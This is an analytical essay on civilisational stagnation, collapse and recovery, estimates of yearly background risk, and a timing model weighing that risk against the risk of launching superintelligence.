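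He thinks political disunity saved Europe. Columbus, for example, failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage and went to Spain instead. When one civilisation faltered, another carried on, a protection Wallace calls "the outside". He fears that globalisation is removing it. Suppose there are five separate civilisations, each with a 20% chance of stagnating in some period. The chance that all five do so is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they merge into one, the chance of stagnation is 20%. Wallace proposes settling space while people still can, because nobody knows when the opportunity will end or whether it will come again.

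Judging by most historians' accounts, the fleets are a weaker example than Wallace suggests. The voyages were state missions that displayed Chinese power and collected tribute, mostly along routes merchants already knew. Historians usually explain the end of the voyages by their cost, the Mongol threat in the north, and rivalry between officials and the court eunuchs who ran the expeditions. Chinese merchants kept trading overseas, often illegally, and the government legalised much of this trade in 1567.

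The Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) is a better example of lost technological progress. In a draft on stagnation written in 2019 and 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez cites the historian Eric Jones, who sees the beginnings of an industrial revolution there. The Chinese had water-powered textile machinery, and their output of cast iron rose sharply. But invaders captured the north in 1127 and the Mongols later conquered the rest, so a visible disaster, the kind Wallace thought less dangerous, may have ended this progress.

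Wallace also mentions the collapse of the classical Mediterranean world. One reader replied that, according to Robert Wright's book *NonZero*, Roman technology had already stagnated at the empire's height, and the centuries after its fall brought better ploughs and harnesses and much wider use of water mills.

His worry that no outside society would be left to continue progress is more convincing than his examples, but the world is not yet in that position. The United States and China are competing to build advanced AI, and neither would stop because the other did. They depend on many of the same chip factories, though, so one failure could set both back.

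### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Falling birth rates could slow progress in almost every country at once. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who judge that humanity is now probably below replacement fertility for the first time. They studied 236 countries and found that fertility is trending downward in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off. Replacement fertility is the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run, about 2.1 in rich countries and slightly more where more children die. World population is still rising because large earlier generations are still having children.

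The economist Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what a permanent decline would do if new ideas come from people. In the simplest version of his model, the stock of knowledge A grows at a rate proportional to the population N:

(dA/dt)/A = αN,

where α is a constant. Suppose N shrinks by 1% a year for ever. All the years of life that anyone will ever live then add up to only 100 times the present population, which is what today's population would live through in a century if it stayed the same size. The world therefore gets one more century's worth of progress at today's rate, spread over the whole of the future. If income per person is growing by 1% a year at the start, it levels off at e, or about 2.7, times its present level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero.

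If ideas also get harder to find, the outcome is worse, with income levelling off at only 60% to 90% above today's. In Jones's model, this happens because the population never stops shrinking. A constant population, even a small one, would keep having ideas, and living standards would rise without limit, though ever more slowly. Jones says that the result is not a forecast and that AI could keep growth going by producing ideas itself.

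Robin Hanson turned a similar argument into a deadline for AI in Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which has doubled about every 24 years. He also assumes that it will keep growing for 30 more years and then shrink along with the population. If the economy doubles every D years while it grows and halves every H years while it shrinks, everything it produces during the decline equals what it would have produced in

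T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

more years of growth. If women have 1.48 children on average, the population halves every 60 years and T is about 43. Adding the first 30 years gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. With 1.68 children the total is 92 years, and with 1.05 it is 58.

Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build human-level AI in that time. If nobody does, he expects innovation to stop, probably for centuries. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he predicts that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually make the population grow again, which would end the pause.

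How worrying this is depends on how far away AI is. Hanson used to think it was probably at least a century off, according to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. That is hard to defend after the progress of 2026. The superforecasters' dates for AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation imply that it has about a 2.4% chance of arriving each year. If that rate holds, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after 73 years is about 17%. Ord's forecast for transformative AI implies a rate of 6% a year, which lowers the chance of it not arriving in that time to about 1%.

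The number of researchers also doesn't have to fall with the population. Only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher. If the population halved three times over 180 years, the world could keep the same number of researchers by raising that share to eight in a thousand. AI could also make up for one of those halvings by doubling the value of each researcher's work, which is the top of the typical range in METR's survey. A smaller economy might still struggle to pay for chip factories, which cost tens of billions of dollars and need a huge market.

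In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Sumner considers three futures: AI progress slows dramatically, robots with human-level intelligence take over almost all jobs, or somebody creates superintelligence. Population decline seems likely to halt innovation only if AI progress slows. In that case even a temporary halt would be dangerous, because a background risk of 0.2% a year amounts to a 45% chance that civilisation fails within 300 years.

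### Banning progress for good

Governments could also stop progress deliberately. Even a ban meant only for superintelligence might be hard to confine to AI, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any given system. If the requirement halved every year, a government would have to lower its limit on computing power about a thousandfold in ten years. It might end up restricting ordinary computing, and with it much of science.

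Such restrictions have usually ended when a country met stronger rivals. From the 1630s, Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and tightly limited foreign trade. The policy lasted more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports. A single world government would have no foreign rivals. Its subjects also couldn't compare it with a more successful country, so they might never learn what they had lost because of the restrictions. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

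A ban would have to survive many changes of leadership to be permanent. If each generation of 25 years had only a 10% chance of lifting it, the ban would have a 1.5% chance of lasting a thousand years. Civilisation could still fail during a temporary ban. A 10% chance of repeal per generation is about 0.42% a year, so with a background risk of failure of 0.2% a year, the chance that civilisation fails before anyone lifts the ban is 0.2/0.62, or about 32%. A world government might lower this figure by preventing wars.

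No government could impose such a ban in 2026. Vinge argued that anyone who gives up a technology merely lets a competitor have it. That argument applies as long as there are competitors, so a lasting ban would first require an unusually strong treaty or a world government.

### Whether anyone would be left to rebuild

A ban leaves factories and universities intact, so people could start again as soon as it ended. After a collapse, enough people would have to survive to rebuild the factories and universities first.

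In a separate 2020 analysis, Rodriguez finds it fairly unlikely that a catastrophe would lead directly to extinction even if it killed 99.99% of people and left about 800,000 alive. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, though a population could recover from as few as 100 to 1,000 people.

The main reason for her optimism is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them do is

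0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%,

or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45%, although it is hard to see why groups that large would be so likely to die out. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which a worldwide famine after a nuclear war would make much less true. But a collapse would at least restore Wallace's outside, since a mistake by one group would no longer affect all the others.

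### Hoyle's one attempt

The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in his 1964 book *Of Men and Galaxies* that survivors could never rebuild an advanced civilisation. He was answering the idea that another intelligent species would take over if humans failed. He wrote that no species could reach high technology once the coal, oil and high-grade metal ores were gone, so every planet gets "one chance, and one chance only" (quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*).

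Metal is the weakest part of this argument because using metal does not destroy it. Most copper ore mined today contains less than 1% copper, while the copper in old electrical cable is nearly pure. One of Wallace's readers objected that people scatter metals as they use them, so collecting them again takes more energy than mining a rich ore. That is true of the traces of metal in household rubbish, but not of bridges, railway lines or ships. Rodriguez describes a machinist who built a whole metalworking shop in the 1980s from scrap, clay, sand and charcoal.

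Fuel is a harder problem because coal can't be reused once it is burned. Rodriguez points out that in 2018 one American mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. The coal lies close to the surface, so reaching it does not require especially advanced technology. Plenty of coal is therefore left, but survivors could not dig it nearly as fast without the mine's enormous machines, or move it far without railways. The coal is also low-grade and unsuitable for making coke, which iron makers used as fuel in the industrial revolution.

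Charcoal can replace coke, and trees grow back, but they need a lot of land. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal mined in England and Wales in 1850 would have taken a forest one and a half times the size of the two countries. A much smaller population would have more forest per person but fewer workers to cut the wood.

Electricity would be easier to replace than heat. According to Rodriguez, researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American's way of life takes about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy in total, and the average European's about 40,000. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, explains in a 2015 *Aeon* essay that concentrated sunlight can raise steam but has difficulty reaching the temperature of a blast furnace (quoted in Isegoria's *Can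 civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*). Industry would still have to burn something, though not necessarily a fossil fuel. An industrial revolution without coal therefore looks slow and difficult but not impossible.

Survivors would also have books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Written instructions would help more than surviving examples of a technology, which are not always enough to recover it. The Pantheon stayed standing, but people largely lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824. Even with books, many skills in medicine and engineering would be difficult to learn.

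### What past collapses show

Past societies have recovered from terrible losses. The video channel A Happier World, in a script based on William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and that Europe's population recovered within two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, but it had the rest of Japan to help it. No disaster on record has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so recovery from a worldwide collapse is untested.

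Many famous collapses destroyed governments more than technology. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. An empire can lose that complexity while its farmers keep all their skills. Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse over 5,000 years, argues that ordinary people were often better off after a state that exploited them fell. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because it would be global, people now depend on systems they cannot run themselves, and some governments have nuclear weapons.

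The industrial revolution is a particular worry because it has happened only once. Farming began independently in several places after the last ice age, so it would probably begin again. Industry spread from Britain before anywhere else could develop it independently, so we can't tell from this one case whether Britain was lucky. Rodriguez assumes that without any help from the past, people would take about 10,000 years to get from farming to industry. She expects surviving tools and books to make recovery much faster. Her best-case guess for the whole recovery from hunting and gathering is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

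Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. She calculates this from the chance that a natural disaster kills everyone first, at a rate of one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.1% over a thousand years. The estimate is less reassuring than it sounds because she assumes that people who survive long enough will industrialise, which Hoyle denied. She has also become more pessimistic since writing the draft, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

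MacAskill roughly estimates a 95% chance of recovery if survivors can still get at coal and 90% if they can't. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't rule it out. Both made these judgements without a comparable case to draw on.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let s be the chance that an attempt reaches the threshold before civilisation fails, counting even a temporary collapse as a failure. Let q be the chance that people can recover from a failure and try again. If both stay the same, the chance of eventual success, P, is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing, recovering and succeeding later:

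P = s + (1 − s)qP, which gives P = s/(1 − q(1 − s)).

| Chance that each attempt succeeds (s) | Eventual success if q = 0.2 | Eventual success if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 98% |

Recovery therefore matters most when the present attempt is likely to fail. If q were exactly 1, as in a version of Vinge's Wheel of Time where civilisation recovered from every collapse, success would be certain in the end.

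The formula is too optimistic if nobody knows s, because a failure is evidence that success is difficult. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The first attempt then has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the odds become nine to one that s is 0.1, and the second attempt has only an 18% chance. With q at 0.8, the chance of eventual success is 98% if s is 0.9 and 36% if s is 0.1, which averages to about 67%. Putting the average s of 0.5 into the formula gives 83%.

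The two chances may also change between attempts. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that each civilisation uses up resources that would have made the next climb easier. Rodriguez thinks there are enough for one recovery or a few, but is much less sure about many. Suppose s is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three successive attempts, and the chance of recovery is 0.8 after the first failure, 0.5 after the second and zero after the third. Eventual success is then

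0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 65%.

A slower climb would lower s because it would leave more time for something else to go wrong. If a civilisation takes 100 years to get from nuclear weapons to the threshold, at a risk of 0.2% a year, it has an 82% chance of reaching it. If expensive energy lengthens this to 300 years, the chance falls to 55%. The dangerous period might also begin sooner, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and a recovering state could find bomb material long before it could make any.

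Other changes could raise s. People would know from the start that nuclear weapons and AI were possible, and could prepare for them earlier than the first civilisation did. Stored AI research, like the time capsule Yudkowsky proposed, might shorten the last stage of redevelopment. Belfield thinks the most important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. If survivors blamed advanced technology for the disaster, they might ban it, and a world that had rebuilt everything else would then stagnate.

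## How large the yearly risk of failure is

The background risk of 0.2% a year used so far is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the real figure directly, because industrial civilisation has arisen only once and has not yet failed. Researchers have instead looked at how long humanity has lasted, asked experts and forecasters for their judgement, and considered why we see no other civilisations.

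### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Rodriguez's figure of one in 870,000 comes from applying the one-in-ten test to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

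The fossil record of other mammals and the rarity of known disasters both fit these limits. The most frequent disaster that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list is a volcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, which may happen once every 17,000 years. People survived a larger one 74,000 years ago.

Stone Age people had no industry, so we can't infer from their survival how often natural disasters would end an industrial civilisation. But even if every eruption of that size ended industry permanently, such eruptions would add only about 0.006% a year to the risk. If the background risk is near 0.2% a year, nearly all of it must come from human activity.

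Humanity's long record of survival puts no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered plagues, because no earlier generation faced them. Modern conditions could also make natural dangers worse, for example by spreading a disease along air routes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that these conditions would need to have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as before for it to carry a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction.

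### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is a misleading guide to disasters that could have killed everyone, because anyone who examines it belongs to a species that survived.

Imagine 200 planets like the Earth. In a given million years, each has a 50% chance of an enormous eruption, and people survive only one eruption in ten. A hundred planets have no eruption. The other hundred do, and ten of those still have people afterwards. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, only ten of which have had an eruption. Their geologists would put the chance at one in eleven, or 9%, when it is actually 50%. If eruptions always killed everyone, geologists would find no eruptions in their planets' past.

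Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this reasoning leaves out how few survivors there would be if eruptions were common. Suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% every million years, and 100,000 safer ones, where it is one in eleven. After 11 million years, about 140 of the dangerous planets and 39,000 of the safer ones still have people. Exactly one eruption has happened on about 54 of those dangerous planets and 3,900 of the safer ones. People who find one eruption in 11 million years are about 70 times as likely to live on a safer planet as on a dangerous one, so the frequency they observe is a good guide to the real one.

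Teruji Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from safety. She could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so their survival is clearly evidence for her that the risk is low. Thomas thinks people on Earth should draw the same conclusion, because they have the same facts. A defender of the shadow could reply that people on Earth were bound to find themselves alive, whatever the risk. Thomas accepts this but denies that it weakens the evidence. He concedes that part of his argument relies on a disputed principle about when people should match their confidence to known chances.

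This dispute makes little difference to estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how their near-certain upper limit on the yearly risk would change if intelligent observers took a very long time to develop. In their basic model, it rose only from one in 14,000 to about one in 12,000. If extinction were frequent, few species would last long enough to do science, and most of those would have developed it unusually early and so would have a short past. A long past would fail to be evidence of low risk only if science almost had to take close to 200,000 years to develop.

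### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The anthropic shadow also has little effect on estimates of the risk of nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. If one nuclear war in ten killed everyone, the correction Ćirković and colleagues propose would raise the estimated frequency of nuclear war by at most about 11%.

The short record is a much bigger problem. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war is

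0.995⁸⁰ ≈ 67%.

If civilisation had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving the eighty years since 1945 would be 67%. At 0.05% a year, it would be 96%. Somebody who thought these two rates equally likely in 1945 should still give the higher one a 41% chance. Eighty years without a failure rule out only risks above about 3.7% a year, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 0.5% risk would take about 600 such years.

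An average also hides how much the risk varies from year to year. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times the upper limit they set, with near certainty, on the yearly risk from natural causes. The extinction risk that year would have been 0.03% to 0.05%. If one nuclear war in ten ended civilisation for good, the risk of that happening in 1962 would have been 3% to 5%. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so the period since then provides no evidence about which assumption is more accurate.

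### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

Because there is so little data, most figures for human-made risks rest on judgement. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six, divided roughly as follows.

| Cause | Chance over a century |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
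| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |

Excluding AI, Ord's estimates combine to about 8.7% over a century, or 0.09% a year. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The yearly risk would be about 0.03% if they were all three times too high, and about 0.3% if they were all three times too low. More than half of the 8.7% comes from unforeseen dangers and the "other" category, so the total reflects a general worry about future technology more than an analysis of any particular threat.

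His figure for nuclear war is very low. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk of an accidental US–Russian nuclear war is 0.9% a year, which implies about a 60% chance within a century. Both estimates can be right only if at most about one in 600 such wars would prevent civilisation from recovering.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which a larger group of forecasters, 169 experts and superforecasters, made predictions and then tried to persuade one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall below 5,000 people.

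Much of the disagreement was about AI. Experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, while superforecasters gave 0.38% and about 2%. The table converts the totals to constant yearly rates and then removes the risk from AI.

| Estimate | Total | Yearly, all causes | Yearly, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 in 100 years | 0.18% | 0.09% |
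| Experts, extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% | 0.008% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 9% by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.09% |

The last column is rough, because median forecasts for separate causes don't add up to the median total. It also excludes disasters caused by AI well short of superintelligence, even though they should count as background risk.

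The extinction figures are too low for civilisational failure because they leave out permanent collapse and stagnation. The catastrophe figures are probably too high. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a disaster would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone, across a wide range of environments, and civilisation could recover from many disasters that killed a tenth of humanity. Ord's 0.09% is the closest match, although it includes some dystopias that could still reach the threshold. On this evidence, 0.2% is somewhat high but within his margin of error. If the yearly risk is 0.09% and the yearly chance of arrival is the 2.4% implied by the superforecasters' AI forecast, the chance that civilisation fails first is a little under 4% instead of 8%.

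The tournament did not settle which group to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long run. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change.

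Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' late dates for AI, but a weaker reason to distrust their judgement of nuclear war.

AI progress could still make their estimates for pandemics out of date. In the institute's separate 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical problems. The 2022 forecasts came before models had anything like this ability. However, Covid-19 killed far more than 100,000 people without bringing civilisation near collapse, so the fivefold increase need not apply to the risk of civilisational failure.

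### Estimates from humanity's place in history

The doomsday argument estimates humanity's remaining time without any information about weapons or diseases. It treats each person as a random choice from everyone who will ever live. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) puts the number of people born so far at about 117 billion. A random person is as likely to be in the first half of humanity as in the second, so there is an even chance that at most another 117 billion people will be born. At 134 million births a year, reaching that number would take about 870 years.

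The same reasoning gives a present yearly risk of 134 million divided by 117 billion, or 0.11%. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a more elaborate version and concludes that the yearly risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2%.

These figures depend heavily on the period chosen. If the present is a random moment in the life of industrial civilisation, which Naudé dates from 1700, the yearly risk is about 1 in 326, or 0.3%. The risk is about 1.2% if the present is a random moment in the nuclear age, and 0.0005% if it is a random moment in the life of the species. The argument does not show which period to use.

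Naudé mentions a different objection, from Ken Olum. A person is more likely to exist at all if humanity lasts a long time and has many members, and this may cancel the doomsday argument. *Apocalypse Now?* rejects this objection. Either way, the doomsday argument is a poor substitute for evidence about actual dangers.

### Naudé's six hard steps

Naudé also argues that the Industrial Revolution began the final phase of human existence. He borrows a model from the physicist Brandon Carter, in which intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than the time available. If life needs k of them in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to

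tᵏ.

If there are six steps, only about a quarter of the planets that complete them in time do so in the first 80% of the period when life is possible. Humans fit this pattern, since they appeared after about 4.5 billion years on a planet that may stay habitable for only one billion more.

Wim Naudé lists at least six steps to the Industrial Revolution, including a large population, useful knowledge, smaller and better-educated families, suitable institutions, a culture that applies science, and cheap energy. Humans took about 300,000 years to complete them, and he concludes that industry probably arrived near the end of humanity's existence.

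That doesn't follow. The Sun sets a deadline for life on Earth, so biologists can say that humans arrived late. Nobody knows of a similar deadline for civilisation, so we can't tell whether industry came late or early. The number six is also doubtful. Naudé got an exponent of 0.6 when he fitted the formula to historical estimates of world output, and then calculated what output would have had to be for the exponent to be 6.

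His argument from physics is sounder. If energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, it would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs within about 400 years, and waste heat would boil the oceans soon afterwards. If a superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year, the same increase would take only about 30 years. The calculation shows that energy use on Earth must stop growing, but not that civilisation must collapse when growth stops. The 30-year version also begins only after an intelligence explosion.

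### The Great Filter

Naudé suggests that the Industrial Revolution may be the "Great Filter". Hanson introduced the term in 1998 for whatever stops lifeless planets from producing civilisations that visibly spread through the galaxy. The filter may lie behind humanity, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead, in which case almost every civilisation that gets this far fails.

Suppose that 100,000 civilisations in the galaxy have reached humanity's present stage and none has spread. The chance that a given civilisation spreads is then probably no more than about one in 100,000. That limit doesn't determine the yearly risk of failure, because about one civilisation in 100,000 would survive either 1,000 years at a constant risk of 1.2% a year or 10,000 years at 0.12% a year. Even if the filter certainly lay ahead, that would be weak evidence about the risk in the next few decades.

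Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that such a filter would have to be very reliable. If 99% of 100,000 civilisations destroyed themselves, 1,000 would remain. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that other civilisations cannot sustain exponential growth, so they might survive for a very long time without becoming visible. This proposal faces the same difficulty, because nearly all of them would have to stay small.

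Anders Sandberg and his colleagues also deny that the silence is surprising. In their simplest example, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. But if each factor can vary over the whole range, there is a 21% chance that the galaxy is empty, because a few very low values are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

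"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" used realistic uncertainties and put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52%, before taking into account that we see no sign of other civilisations. Taking that into account raised the chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations were included. The observations lowered the estimate of how often life begins by a factor of up to 10³⁷, but lowered the median lifetime of a civilisation by less than half. The step that makes civilisations rare is therefore probably one that humanity has already passed, and the absence of visible civilisations is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon fail.

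This conclusion could change, because it depends on scientists knowing much less about how life begins than about how long civilisations last. Bostrom has said he hopes that searches for extraterrestrial life find nothing. Life that arose independently on Mars, for example, would suggest that life begins easily, which would make a filter ahead of us more likely.

### Whether an intelligence explosion could explain the silence

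An intelligence explosion that destroyed its makers would leave behind a superintelligence, which could probably spread through space more easily than they could. Such disasters would explain why we see no signs of alien civilisations only if nearly every superintelligence also destroyed itself, stayed at home or remained hidden.

Settling the whole galaxy would take around ten million years by most estimates, which is very short compared with the galaxy's age. A superintelligence that began to expand 100 million years ago should have arrived by now. A survey of 100,000 other galaxies found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight.

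The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is therefore evidence that expanding superintelligences have been very rare. Civilisations may usually fail before they can create one, but Sandberg and colleagues give good reason to think that very few civilisations ever arise.

Observation selection complicates even this inference, because humans would probably never have evolved if a superintelligence had settled the Earth long ago. By Thomas's reasoning, though, the fact that nobody settled the Earth is still evidence that such expansion is rare.

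## Whether the danger of failing first is a reason to hurry

A superintelligence that turned out well could help prevent wars, stop new plagues and remove much of the background risk that civilisation now faces every year. That is a reason to build one soon, as Yudkowsky once wanted to. But building it could cause a catastrophe, and researchers might make that less likely if they had more time.

Background risk always gives some reason to hurry, because it accumulates over time. Transition risk creates no general presumption for or against delay, according to the EA Forum's entry on Bostrom's distinction. The case for delay depends on how fast transition risk falls while people wait.

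### How long to wait

Let p(T) be the transition risk if somebody launches a superintelligence T years from now, and suppose that a successful launch ends the background risk, h. Civilisation has to survive both the wait and the launch, so its chance of success is

e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T)).

Waiting improves the overall chance of success as long as p, the chance that the intelligence explosion goes badly, falls each year by more than h × (1 − p), where h is the yearly chance that civilisation fails first. We multiply h by 1 − p because a civilisation that fails during the wait loses only the chance of success it had.

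Suppose that p is 20% today and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (a continuous rate of 0.1). The best time to launch is when p has fallen to h/(0.1 + h). If h is 0.2%, that level is about 2%, which p reaches after 23 years. If h is 1%, it is about 9%, which p reaches after 8 years.

| Years of waiting | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success if h is 0.2% | Chance of success if h is 1% |
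|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 9% | 90% | 84% |
| 23 | 2% | 94% | 78% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 82% | 37% |

If h is 0.2%, even waiting a century is slightly better than launching at once. If h is 1%, waiting twenty years is slightly worse than not waiting, and if h is 2.5% or more, there is no reason to wait. Ord's risk estimates, excluding AI, come to about 0.09% a year, which would make the best wait 31 years.

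Delay might raise h, because AI just short of superintelligence could help more people make weapons in the meantime. If h starts at 0.2% and grows by 5% of its value each year, the best wait falls from 23 years to about 16. A treaty that slowed the race could instead lower h, since much of the danger in those years comes from governments that fear losing the race.

Safety research might also slow down. If it removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait with h at 0.2% would still be 18 years, but waiting that long would raise the chance of success by only a third of a percentage point. With h at 1%, it would be better to launch at once. If research stopped for good after five years, when p had fallen to 12%, further delay would only add danger.

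The formula also assumes that whoever launches the superintelligence cares about the survival of civilisation. A leader may care more about staying alive or in power. If the yearly chance of dying or losing power is 5%, a leader who follows the same rule would accept a transition risk of up to 33%, although the right limit for civilisation is 2%.

In 2014 Bostrom leaned towards going slowly. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the online reading guide to his book, he judged that the risks of the period before AI were low compared with the risk from AI itself, so he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. It would bring superintelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding.

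In a passage reproduced in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), Bostrom goes further and argues that a wise and politically unified world "could afford to go slow", because natural risks are small. It could put off machine intelligence and other dangerous technologies until it had improved its education and decision-making. That reasoning does not apply to the present world, where nearly all the background risk comes from people, and Bostrom acknowledged that humanity is neither unified nor wise in the sense he meant.

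In the reading guide, Kenzi Amodei objects that the Great Filter is a reason to worry more about dangers that come before AI. But if Sandberg and colleagues are right that civilisations hardly ever arise, we can learn little about h from the empty sky.

### Bostrom's argument from ordinary deaths

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds much more reason to hurry because he considers only the interests of people alive now, leaving the effect on future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

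His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

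(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If a superintelligence could add only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is less stark if people can wait for safety research. One case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is almost the same as the example above, with a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year. Bostrom calculates a best wait of eight months, compared with 23 years in the example.

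Nearly all of that difference comes from what counts as a loss during the wait. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than twelve times the illustrative 0.2% for civilisational failure. With 2.5% in place of h, the formula above also advises launching at once. (Bostrom's model allows a few months partly because the years people live while waiting count for something too.)

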